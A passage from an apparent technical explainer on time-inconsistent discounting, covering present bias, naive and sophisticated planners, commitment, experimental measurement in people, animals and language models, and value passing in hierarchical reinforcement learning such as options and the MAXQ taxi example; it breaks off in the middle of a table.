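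Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) produced the same kind of procrastination in a simulation, described in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Their agent had an exact model of its environment and searched up to ten steps ahead. One action gave a reward of 4 immediately, and the other gave 1,000 only after the agent had chosen it six times in a row. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward received 792 in total, and one that always pursued the large reward received 33,000.

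At one of the eleven hyperbolic settings tested, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and then start working towards the 1,000. It never started, and earned 792. However, the discount formula that Lamont and colleagues print implies that the agent should have pursued the 1,000 immediately. The run therefore illustrates endless procrastination but is poor evidence about which hyperbolic curves cause it.

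Exponential and power discounting led to no detected inconsistent actions. The agent with power discounting took the small reward for about 100 steps, then switched between the small and large rewards, and finally pursued only the large one, earning 15,412 in total. Its behaviour changed as its horizon grew, which the theorem allows.

### Present bias and β-δ discounting

Economists often study these reversals with a simpler discount function, β-δ discounting, which gives an immediate outcome a weight of 1 and an outcome t steps away a weight of βδ^t. δ is an ordinary discount factor, like γ. A β below 1 adds present bias, which is extra weight on the immediate outcome. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) attributes the model to the economist David Laibson, who used it in several papers in the 1990s. Phelps and Pollak published an earlier version in 1968.

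With β = 0.9 and δ = 1, the payments of 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days are worth 90 and 99, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, the 100 has its full value and the 110 is still worth 99, so the agent takes the 100. Unlike the hyperbolic discounter, it changes its mind only when the smaller payment becomes immediate, because until then β reduces both payments by the same factor.

The same bias makes people put off unpleasant tasks. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost anyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, a person with δ = 1 compares seven hours now with 8β hours later, and puts off the work if β is below 7/8.

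### Naive and sophisticated agents

A present-biased agent's behavior also depends on whether it expects to be biased later. A naive agent assumes it will carry out the plan it makes now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare both with a time-consistent agent, using β = 1/2 for the biased agents and δ = 1 for all three.

In their example, someone must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing the report rises from 3 in week 1 to 5, 8 and then 13. The benefit of the report arrives later and does not depend on when the person writes it. The consistent agent therefore writes it in week 1, when the cost is lowest.

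In week 1, the naive agent compares a cost of 3 now with half of next week's cost of 5. Since 2.5 is less than 3, it waits. It waits again in week 2, when it compares 5 with 4, and in week 3, when it compares 8 with 6.5. It then has to write the report in week 4 and miss the best film.

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows that in week 3 it would put off the report, because 6.5 is less than 8. If it waited in week 2, it would therefore end up writing the report in week 4, at a cost of 13. In week 2 it values that cost at 6.5, which is more than the cost of 5 for writing the report immediately, so it would write the report then. In week 1 it can wait, because it knows it will write the report in week 2, and 2.5 is less than 3.

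Now suppose each agent has one free cinema ticket, so the same numbers are rewards. The consistent agent waits for the 13. The naive agent plans to do the same, but in week 3 it takes the 8, because the 13 is worth only 6.5 to it then. The sophisticated agent foresees this. In week 2, it would take the 5 rather than wait for the 8, which is worth only 4 to it then. In week 1, it therefore expects only 5 if it waits. That 5 is worth 2.5 to it in week 1, so it uses the ticket at once for a film worth 3.

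| Agent | Writes the report | Cost | Uses the ticket | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |
| Naive | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |

Knowing that it will be impatient later helps the agent with the report but hurts it with the ticket. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks of this kind, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one. This limits procrastination on the report, where the cost is immediate. With the ticket, the reward is immediate, and the agent is more likely to give in now because it expects to give in later.

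Even a slight bias toward the present, with β just below 1, can cause large losses. When the unpleasant part of a task comes immediately, a naive agent can lose a little each time it postpones the task, and these losses can add up. A sophisticated agent knows when it will eventually act, so its loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. When the reward comes immediately, the naive agent makes only one small mistake, and the sophisticated agent can have the large loss. Because it expects to give in during the last period, it can decide to give in one period earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat back to the first period.

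A sophisticated agent may even act earlier than a consistent one. Suppose an agent can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The later benefits are 12, 18 and 18, respectively, and the immediate losses are 3, 8 and 13. The consistent agent chooses Saturday, for a net benefit of 10. The sophisticated agent knows that on Saturday it would put the paper off until Sunday, so it writes the paper on Friday, for a net benefit of 9. The naive agent ends up writing it on Sunday, for a net benefit of 5.

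Calling the lower figures losses requires choosing which of the agent's conflicting preferences to judge by. O'Donoghue and Rabin take a long-run view by imagining a period before the first choice, when the agent has no reason to favour any later period. He and Zhou (2021) argue in *Who Are I* that no uniform criterion exists for ranking the ways of dealing with inconsistency. Someone who prioritises the agent's current preferences could defend each of the naive agent's delays. That defence fails for the moving-window agent because at every step it would rather stop than never receive anything.

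### Commitment and its costs

An agent that expects to change its mind can try to prevent it. Strotz described an agent that chooses a plan at the start and binds itself to follow it, even if it later wants something else. The commitment may be a contract, a locked savings account or a program that fixes the agent's later actions.

If the sophisticated agent with the cinema ticket could commit in week 1, it would choose the film worth 13. Discounted to week 1, that film is worth 6.5, while using the ticket at once is worth 3, so the agent would give up as much as 3.5 in value to commit. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to wait for that film. For this reason, O'Donoghue and Rabin regard the use of Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people partly foresee their own lapses.

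An agent is still biased when it chooses what to commit to. If the person with the report could commit in week 1, they would commit to writing it in week 2, which they would have done anyway. They would choose week 1 only if they committed earlier, while all four Saturdays were still in the future. Commitment can also be harmful if circumstances change. Someone who locks up their savings until December may be unable to pay for an urgent repair in June.

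### Planning as a game between successive selves

An agent that cannot bind itself can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each self controls one action and ranks outcomes by its own weights. The agent looks for an equilibrium, a plan that no self wants to depart from at its own step, given what later selves will do. If the game has a finite number of steps, the agent can find one by working backwards from the last step, as the sophisticated agent did with the report.

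Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent's weights change after one step. At step 1, it gives the next three rewards weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 at once, which is worth 8. Or it can take 1 now and then choose between two continuations:

- a reward of 3 at step 2, for a total value of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- a reward of 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3, for a total value of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9.

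The agent initially prefers the second continuation, which it values at 9. But at step 2 its weights for the two remaining rewards will be 3 and 1, so it will value the first continuation at 9 and the second at 6. It will then choose the first, which it initially valued at only 5. A naive agent doesn't foresee this switch, so it expects 9 and gets 5. A sophisticated agent does foresee it and takes the reward of 4 immediately, for a value of 8. It would give up at most one unit of value for the ability to commit to the second continuation, because committing would raise its value from 8 to 9.

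This kind of planning also helps the moving-window agent. In one equilibrium, it stops at the first even-numbered step it reaches. At step 1, it waits because it expects to collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it stops because it expects to wait at step 3, which would leave nothing within its two-step window. It therefore earns 2/3 instead of nothing.

The same agent has another equilibrium, in which it stops at odd-numbered steps and earns 1/2 at step 1. Here the agent can choose the better one, because its first self moves first. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists under their general conditions, but they find no satisfactory general account of how the selves would settle on one. They regard multiple equilibria as another reason to choose a time-consistent discount function. The agent must also know exactly how its weights will change.

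An agent that distrusts its later selves can also accept a needless loss. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, an agent with β = 1/2 must act exactly once in three periods. The immediate rewards are 0, 5 and 1, and the delayed penalties are 1, 8 and 0. Waiting until period 3 would bring a net gain of 1. But the agent knows that in period 2 it would take the reward of 5 despite the later penalty of 8, for a net loss of 3. It therefore acts in period 1 and accepts a loss of 1.

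Such conflicts can also come from preferences that penalise variance or distort probabilities, as He and Zhou mention. An agent can become inconsistent by combining goals with different discount factors, too.

### How large the loss can grow

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a network of possible stages. Each link is an action with a cost, and the agent needs a route from the start to the goal. The paper considers a naive agent with δ = 1. The agent counts the cost of the next action in full, multiplies all later costs by β, and chooses the route with the lowest discounted total. It repeats this calculation after each action.

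In one of their examples, an agent with β = 1/2 can choose among three routes:

| Route | Costs in order | Actual total | Apparent total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A and B | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through C and D | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through C and E | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent goes to C, intending to continue through D. At C, the route through D appears to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and the route through E appears to cost 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent changes its plan and goes through E, the route with the highest actual cost of the three.

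An agent that is free to quit may also waste work on a project it never finishes. Suppose a project needs two actions, which take 1 and then 4 units of effort, and gives a reward of 7 units at the end. At the start, an agent with β = 1/2 values the effort at 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward at 3.5, so it begins. After the first action, it values the remaining effort at 4 and still values the reward at 3.5, so it quits. A consistent agent would finish and gain 2 units.

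Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week's effort costs 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two, and passing the course is worth 16. The student does nothing in week 1. In week 2, doing one project now and one later appears to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both until week 3 appears to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The student leaves both, but in week 3 the work costs 9 and the reward seems worth only 8, so the student drops the course. An earlier deadline for one of the projects can prevent this.

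If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, the student completes both projects and passes. Taking away an option can never help a time-consistent agent in this way.

The loss can be far greater in a long project. Suppose an agent can finish now with 1 unit of effort or postpone the work with none, and each delay multiplies the effort needed to finish by μ. To the agent, postponing once appears to multiply that effort by βμ. If μ is below 1/β, then βμ is less than 1, so the naive agent postpones at every opportunity. After n delays, finishing takes μ^n units of effort instead of 1. With β = 0.9 and effort that grows by 10% per delay, finishing takes 17 times the original effort after 30 delays and almost 14,000 times after 100.

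Losses this large require many opportunities to postpone. Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the ratio between the agent's cost and the lowest possible cost grows exponentially with the size of the network, the network must contain a large version of this procrastination structure, a long path with separate routes to the goal from many points along it. One reason is that each action can multiply the lowest possible cost of finishing by at most 1/β. The loss is therefore limited when the project is short or the cost of finishing stays the same.

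These results describe the worst possible projects and assume that the bias parameter β stays constant. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes later work in which β varies randomly from step to step. The worst-case ratio may then grow exponentially or remain constant, depending on how β varies.

### Learning with a fixed starting point

Designers sometimes want a learning agent to use hyperbolic weights without abandoning its plans. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) does this by fixing the discount function at the start of a task. The paper writes d_t for the weight the agent gives at the start to a reward t steps later. At step t, the agent multiplies the value of the next state by d_(t+1)/d_t. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, this factor rises from 0.5 at the first step to 0.91 at the tenth. The agent's choice therefore depends on how many steps have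 passed as well as on its current state.

If the length of the task is known, the agent can calculate the best plan by working backwards from the end. This is impractical in large problems, so Moghimi and colleagues also adapt a 2019 method by Fedus and colleagues. That method learns values for several exponential discount factors and takes a weighted sum of them to approximate a hyperbolic curve. Because the weights are the same at every step, the curve restarts each time the agent acts.

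The 2026 version multiplies the weight on each discount factor γ_i by γ_i^t at step t, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99, so it multiplies the value of a reward one step away by 0.745. After five steps, 97% of the weight is on the factor of 0.99, and the agent multiplies the value of the next reward by 0.974. Apart from the rescaling, the agent gives rewards at each remaining date the same weight as it did at the start, so its discounting satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

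Moghimi and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 Atari video games, using the same hyperbolic discounting in both. They trained each agent on 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, and repeated each test three times. The time-consistent version did better in 39 games. Its improvement averaged 39.89% with a median of 18.14%, which suggests that large gains in some games raised the average. It kept a considerable advantage when they gave an inconsistent agent the elapsed time too, so having that information does not explain the result. The comparison does not show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting.

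Moghimi and colleagues also tested a simulated investor with two possible purchases, one costing 100 halfway through the task and the other costing 150 at the end. When both purchases were equally valuable, exponential and hyperbolic discounting produced similar behaviour. When the later purchase was worth twice as much, a risk-neutral hyperbolic investor was substantially more likely to make the early one over 30 periods. The investor follows weights that favour the early purchase from the start, so it does not abandon a plan, although the researchers describe the result as a preference reversal.

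The method currently works only for agents with a discrete set of actions. In endless tasks, the hyperbolic step-by-step discount factor approaches 1, so the usual guarantee that the agent's estimates will converge no longer holds. One remedy is to cap the factor below 1, which makes the discounting exponential once the factor reaches the cap.

Fixing the weights also makes the agent's initial preferences override all its later ones, so the designer has to decide when the task starts. Suppose a forester with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.2 a year can fell a stand in year 10 for 10 units or in year 30 for 30 units. If the forester fixes the weights today, the harvests are worth 3.3 and 4.3, so the forester plans to wait until year 30. If the forester fixes them in year 10, the early harvest is worth 10 and the later one 6, so the forester fells at once. Either way, the forester is time-consistent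 from the day the weights are fixed.

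## How people, animals and language models discount in practice

The agents described so far have explicit discount functions, but researchers have to infer how people, animals and language models discount by observing their choices. Hyperbolic curves often fit these choices better than exponential ones, but a good fit does not show why the agent chose as it did.

### Measuring a discount rate

In the standard test, an agent chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the researcher varies the amounts until the agent values them equally. If someone values 100 today as much as 125 in 50 days, a payment 50 days away has a weight of 100/125, or 0.8. A hyperbola with k = 0.005 a day fits this answer, but so does an exponential curve with γ = 0.9955 a day. To tell them apart, the researcher has to repeat the test at other delays. At 200 days, the hyperbola gives a weight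 of 0.5 and the exponential curve gives 0.41.

Animals have to learn the options by experience. In an adjusting-delay task, a pigeon chooses repeatedly between a little food after a fixed delay and more food after an adjustable delay. The experimenter lengthens the adjustable delay when the bird keeps choosing the larger reward, and shortens it when the bird keeps choosing the smaller one. The delay settles near the point where the bird values both options equally.

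In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues trace the formula 1/(1+kt) to 1987 work by the psychologist James Mazur. George Ainslie had earlier divided the reward by its delay, which makes any immediate reward infinitely valuable. Mazur added 1 to the denominator, which prevents this, and the parameter k lets the curve differ between individuals.

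A questionnaire that people answer on a single day can show that they discount hyperbolically, but not whether they will abandon their plans, which experiments with real effort test. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and again when the work was about to start. Workers who then moved tasks to the later week, without learning anything new, were time-inconsistent.

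### What else affects the choices

A person in an experiment can look impatient because they doubt that the experimenter will pay, just as a forester can look impatient because they fear a fire. A need for cash can have the same effect. A forester with a debt due this week may have to fell the stand whatever the value of γ.

Another problem is that twice as much money may not bring twice as much benefit. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 now and 121 in a year. If benefit rises in proportion to money, a benefit in a year has 0.83 times the weight of the same benefit now, which implies a discount rate of 21% a year. If benefit rises with the square root of money, the two payments bring benefits of 10 and 11, so the weight is 0.91 and the rate is only 10%. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, by Andreoni and Sprenger, presents a way to measure both the discount rate and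 how benefit rises with money.

In a convex time budget, participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later payment, and any money left for later earns interest. Someone whose benefit rises in proportion to money will usually put the whole sum on one date, while someone who benefits less from each extra unit has a reason to split it. Researchers vary the interest rate and the dates to estimate both how much people discount later payments and how quickly the benefit of extra money diminishes. They can also estimate β, the present-bias parameter, by comparing choices in which the earlier payment comes today with choices in which both payments are in the future.

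Money poses a further problem that even a perfect measure of curvature would not solve, because people can spend it at a different time from when they receive it. As Ramsey's distinction between money and utility implies, someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, so their choice reflects the interest rate rather than their patience. Many participants in these experiments choose to receive all the money on one date, which fits this explanation.

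Participants cannot borrow or save effort as they can money, so experiments with unpleasant tasks avoid the problem. But these experiments also have a weakness, because a participant may put off work after finding the tasks duller than expected or the day busy. In either case, the participant has learned something new, so changing the plan is not time-inconsistent.

### Present bias for money and for effort

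In *Working over Time* (2013, journal version 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger followed participants over time as they allocated real work, and compared the results with a companion study that used payments. Participants showed very little time inconsistency for money but considerably more present bias for effort. A participant's present bias in allocating work also helped predict whether they wanted a commitment device to bind them to their earlier choice.

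This link to commitment makes it less likely that the changes in allocation were only noise or a response to new information. It also suggests that some participants knew about their bias. Participants who were unaware of their bias would not have wanted the commitment device, so demand for it cannot measure how many people are biased.

The contrast between money and effort is less clear in the wider literature. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. On average, people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely between studies, mainly according to whether the reward was money or something else. There was also modest selective reporting in favour of present bias, and correcting for it weakened the effect of reward type.

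Some studies of money may miss present bias because their earliest payment is not immediate. Researchers often delay it slightly so that both payments are equally easy to collect. *How Soon is Now?* points out that this delay may explain why several recent studies found little or no present bias for money. Under β-δ discounting, β applies equally to a payment tomorrow and a payment next month, so comparing the two cannot reveal present bias.

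Uncertainty may also hide present bias. Reddinger found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. Many experiments ask people for a series of choices and carry out one at random, so any single choice will probably have no effect. Such experiments may underestimate the bias people show when they know they must start work now.

### Discounting in 61 countries

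Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries for *The globalizability of temporal discounting*. Participants first chose between about 10% of a typical monthly household income now and 10% more than that in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). People who took the $500 then chose between $500 now and $600 in a year, and if they still took the $500, the later offer rose to $750. People who chose to wait were then offered less for waiting, first $510 and then $505. Further questions covered payments the participant had to make and sums ten times as large.

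Ruggeri and colleagues scored each person from 0, for always choosing the patient option, to 19, for never choosing it. The average score was 10.3, and country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in scores, so nationality is a fairly weak predictor of a person's patience.

The survey also tested for five patterns that a single exponential discount rate does not predict. One was the static version of present bias, in which someone prefers $500 now to $550 in a year but also prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. At least one pattern appeared in 54% of participants. The most common was discounting gains more than losses, which appeared in 40.1%. Greater patience with larger sums appeared in 13.8%, and the rate of present bias was between these two. All the choices were hypothetical, but Ruggeri and colleagues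 cite evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real.

People in richer countries discounted less on average, but were slightly more likely to show present bias. This makes sense if people in difficult circumstances take the earlier payment both times, because they then discount steeply without reversing their choices. A person's income relative to the local median did not predict their overall discounting score.

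Inflation was strongly linked to discounting, especially when it was extreme. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 at the end of that year will buy only what $367 buys now, so even a perfectly patient person should choose $500 today over $550 in a year. They should also put off payments, because money will be worth less later. Yet people in countries with severe hyperinflation discounted gains extremely steeply without doing the same for payments, so the falling value of money cannot fully explain their choices. A shortage of cash does not explain all the results either, since people with more debt tended to discount less.

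*Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* reports that Wang and colleagues, in an earlier survey of students in 45 countries, found little or no correlation between discounting and income, inflation or interest rates. The students may have been too similar financially to show the effects that appear in a broader sample.

### Maximising the rate of reward

Sutlief and colleagues argue that hyperbolic discounting need not be an error. They consider an agent that repeatedly faces the same kinds of choice and maximises its reward per unit of time. Waiting for one reward delays every later opportunity, so the agent has a reason to discount delayed rewards even if it has no pure time preference.

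Suppose a bird waits 6 seconds without food before each choice. It can then get 2.5 units of food after another 2.5 seconds or 5 units after another 8.5 seconds. Over the whole cycle, the smaller reward brings 2.5/8.5 = 0.29 units a second and the larger one brings 5/14.5 = 0.34, so the bird should choose the larger reward.

To find the discount function, let T be the time the bird spends outside the option in each cycle, here 6 seconds. If it receives a reward r after a delay t, its rate is r/(T+t). An immediate reward v would give a rate of v/T. The two are equally good when

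v/T = r/(T+t), so v = r/(1+t/T).

This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/T. The value of k depends on the environment, so the same bird will look more patient when choices come further apart. If T falls from 6 seconds to 2, the smaller reward brings 0.56 units a second and the larger one 0.48, so the bird should switch to the smaller reward. Sutlief and colleagues cite several experiments in which shorter gaps between trials produced steeper discounting.

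Adding the same delay to both options can reverse the bird's preference again. With T at 2 seconds and an extra 4 seconds before either reward, the rates return to 0.29 and 0.34, so the larger reward is better. Similar reversals make a hyperbolic discounter abandon its plans, but the bird will keep to its choice. The 4 seconds it has waited still count towards the length of the cycle, so the larger reward still gives the higher rate. A hyperbolic curve measured across separate tasks therefore does not prove that an agent is time-inconsistent.

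If the agent also earns rewards outside the option, at an average rate of ρ, the immediate equivalent becomes

v = (r − ρt) × T/(T+t).

ρt is the opportunity cost, or what the agent could have earned elsewhere during the delay. With T and t both at 5 seconds and ρ at 0.2 units a second, a reward of 2 is worth 0.5 now, or 25% of its size. A reward of 5 is worth 2, or 40%. A loss of 5 is equivalent to losing 3 now, or 60%. The agent seems to discount large rewards less than small ones and losses less than gains, although it applies the same rule to all three.

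People show both patterns in questionnaires, but the account explains them less well there. Someone who chooses $550 in a year can keep earning money in the meantime, and Sutlief and colleagues show that the opportunity cost then disappears from the formula. They use this to explain why people's curves are often shallower than those of animals, which usually cannot earn anything else while they wait. But without the opportunity cost, the formula discounts large and small sums equally, and gains and losses equally, so it cannot explain why 40.1% of participants in the 61-country survey discounted gains more than losses.

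The theory also fits one-off choices poorly. Taking $500 now does not bring the next such offer sooner, so there is no cycle over which to calculate a rate. A hyperbolic discounter in that situation may instead be responding to an unknown hazard, as Sozou proposed.

### Why animals still choose too impatiently

Animals often choose a smaller, earlier reward even when waiting for a larger one would earn them more reward per unit of time. They do much better when they have to accept or refuse a single option. Sutlief and colleagues propose the malapportionment hypothesis to explain both results: animals and people correctly judge the rates of reward inside and outside an option but underweight the time they spend outside it.

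Suppose the bird treats the 6 seconds between choices as only 1.8. The smaller reward then seems to bring 0.58 units a second (2.5/4.3) and the larger one 0.49 (5/10.3), so the bird wrongly takes the smaller. The same mistake does no harm when the bird has to accept or refuse a single option, because it should accept if food comes faster inside the option than outside, and it still judges both rates correctly.

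Most other mistakes would affect both kinds of decision. A bird that overestimated how much food it could find elsewhere would choose too impatiently, but it would also refuse options worth taking. Overestimating the time spent inside an option, while judging its rate correctly, would produce the same behaviour as underweighting the time outside, so existing results do not show which of these two mistakes animals make. Sutlief and colleagues built the hypothesis to fit published findings and have not tested it in a new experiment. If it is correct, measured discounting curves will be steeper than the best possible ones, and reward size will affect discounting less than it should.

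Stephens and Anderson's experiments with blue jays (2001) suggest that animals might neglect the time between choices because a short-term rule can do well over the long run. A bird using such a rule picks the option that gives more food per second, counting only the time until the food arrives. Offered the two rewards above, it compares 2.5/2.5 = 1 with 5/8.5 = 0.59 and wrongly takes the smaller reward.

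Suppose the bird is feeding at a patch and has already eaten the first 2.5 units. If it stays, it gets another 2.5 in 6 seconds, or 0.42 units a second. If it leaves, it spends 6 seconds travelling and 2.5 seconds waiting for the next 2.5 units, or 0.29 a second. The bird stays under this rule, which also gives the higher long-run rate. The amounts and times are the same as before, but the bird now counts the travel time because it comes before the next food. An animal that usually chooses between staying and leaving could do well with this rule and still fail in the laboratory.

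Whether impatience is an error depends on which choices the agent normally faces and what it loses by taking the earlier reward. The effort experiments are better evidence of error than a hyperbolic curve, because some of the people who changed their plans had wanted to stop themselves from changing them.

### Asking language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put similar questions to large language models, asking them to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. The weight for that delay is $1,000 divided by the later sum, so if the sum is $2,000 at 12 months, the weight is 0.5.

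A hyperbola closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across the other models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened as model size increased. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with inconsistent answers from this analysis, so the trend applies only to models that produced a usable curve.

They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone does not establish this, because the weight also depends on the discount rate, k. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.1 a month gives an outcome 60 months away a weight of 0.14, while an exponential curve that falls by 1% a month gives it 0.55.

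*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later (about $25, $55 or $85). A model with any ordinary discount function should choose the later sum more often as the premium for waiting rises, and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several designed to reason before answering, did not show this pattern, so it makes little sense to ask whether those models discount hyperbolically or exponentially.

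Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard 27-question psychological test designed for people. The models had a daily discount rate k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment 30 days away keeps at least 87% of its value for the models and about 72% for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen but made an 8-billion-parameter version more patient, so a small change in the prompt can alter the apparent discount rate.

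Models can also repeat what they have read about discounting. In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It took the earlier payment at 17 cents but not at 16, which implies a weight of 0.80 to 0.85 for the extra three weeks. Asked to explain, the model mentioned hyperbolic discounting but said the earlier payment came one week sooner, when it came three weeks sooner, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it made the choice.

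### From stated choices to behaviour

A language model with a stable preference between dates may still choose badly when given a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, the study's main model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, kept the same preference when the researchers swapped the order of the options. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still chose the ten-year option in about half of cases. Its choice now depended on the order of the options, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 had little effect.

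Only the leading commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered coherently 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. A score on one range of deadlines therefore does not show how such models will handle another.

Studies of preferences other than time preference also give reason for caution, because they show that consistent answers are not enough to predict what a model will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the stated choices of each of seven models. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes how Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to make them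 work harder, with no reliable effect. It also cites earlier work in which models gave nearly identical accounts of their values but often acted differently.

When a model acts over many steps, short-sighted behaviour can also come from poor planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore fits a discount factor alongside separate terms for looking only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and choosing at random. A single discount factor cannot describe a model that plans ahead on only some decisions.

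*EconEvals* (2025) tested models on business tasks lasting 100 periods, including setting prices as demand changed. In the easiest version of the pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated the changes in 10 of 12 trials, while GPT-5 adapted far less well. A model that lacks the skill to foresee a change in demand will lose later profits even if it values them as much as present ones.

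Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many turns to future work. A direct test would give several models a discounting questionnaire and a long task in which an early sacrifice raises the final score, then check whether models with a lower k make the sacrifice more often. It would also have to check that each model understood that the sacrifice would raise its score.

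## How value passes between long-term goals and subgoals

An early sacrifice, such as money spent on an access road, often brings a benefit only through a subgoal. To judge whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, an agent needs to know what resources the subgoal requires, how long it takes and what it makes possible. A hierarchical agent estimates these values at several levels, and an error in passing them between levels can change its choices as much as a different discount factor γ would.

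### One decision that lasts many steps

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extends the usual notion of an action to include options. An option's policy is closed-loop, meaning that the agent keeps responding to events as it follows the policy. For example, a forester who decides to repair a road may spend years on the work, ordering gravel one year and clearing a landslide the next, but "repair the road" is still a single choice in the larger plan.

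Treating the repair as one choice does not make it any shorter. If an option lasts N steps, the agent can split its discounted sum at the moment the option ends:

(r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(N−1) r_(N−1)) + γ^N (r_N + γ r_(N+1) + …)

The first bracket, R, is the discounted reward earned during the option. The second bracket is the value of the state s′ in which the option ends, measured from that moment. The agent reaches s′ only after N steps, so it multiplies that value by γ^N:

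V(s) = E[R + γ^N V(s′)],

where E means the expected value. With N = 1, this is the ordinary equation for a single action.

Suppose the repair costs 1 unit a year for three years and then allows a harvest worth 20 units, and the forester's discount factor γ is 0.95. The discounted costs are 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.85 and the discounted harvest is 20 × 0.95^3 = 17.15, so the plan is worth 14.3. Working backwards from the harvest gives a value of 18 at the start of the third year, 16.1 at the start of the second, and 14.3 at the start of the first. The two calculations agree because both measure delay in years. A forester who multiplied the harvest by 0.95 only once, because the repair was one decision, would overvalue the plan by 1.9.

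The agent often does not know N in advance. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses the joint probability of each duration and resulting state, because the two may be linked. Suppose the repair is equally likely to take one year and leave timber worth 20, or to take five years, by which time storms have cut the timber's value to 10. Leaving out costs, the plan is worth ½(0.95 × 20 + 0.774 × 10) = 13.4. Multiplying the average discount by the average value gives only 12.9, because this ignores that the better harvest also comes sooner.

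### The taxi and its four terms

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, divides the value of a situation into parts that belong to different levels of the goal hierarchy. He illustrates it with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi has to collect a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to one of the four. Every action subtracts 1 point from the taxi's total reward, a delivery adds 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place subtracts a further 10.

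The whole task has two subtasks, Get and Put. In Get, the taxi navigates to the passenger and picks them up. In Put, it navigates to the destination and drops them off. Both use the same lower subtask, Navigate, which consists of single moves north, south, east or west.

In Dietterich's example, the taxi is one square from the passenger. It needs one move, one pickup, seven more moves and one putdown, which cost 10 in total, and it then earns 20. Without discounting, the situation is worth 10. MAXQ reaches this figure with the equation

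Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Q is the value of choosing a in state s as part of task i, where a may be a subtask or a single action. V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while carrying out a. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects from the end of a until the end of i. The agent splits V(a, s) the same way at each level down until it reaches a single action. In the table, the first column of numbers is Dietterich's, and the second applies γ = 0.95 to the same trip.

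| Part of the value | What it includes | No discounting | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move north | One move | −1 | −1 |
| Completing Navigate after the move | Nothing, because the taxi has arrived | 0 | 0 |
| Completing Get after Navigate | Picking up the passenger | −1 | −0.95 |
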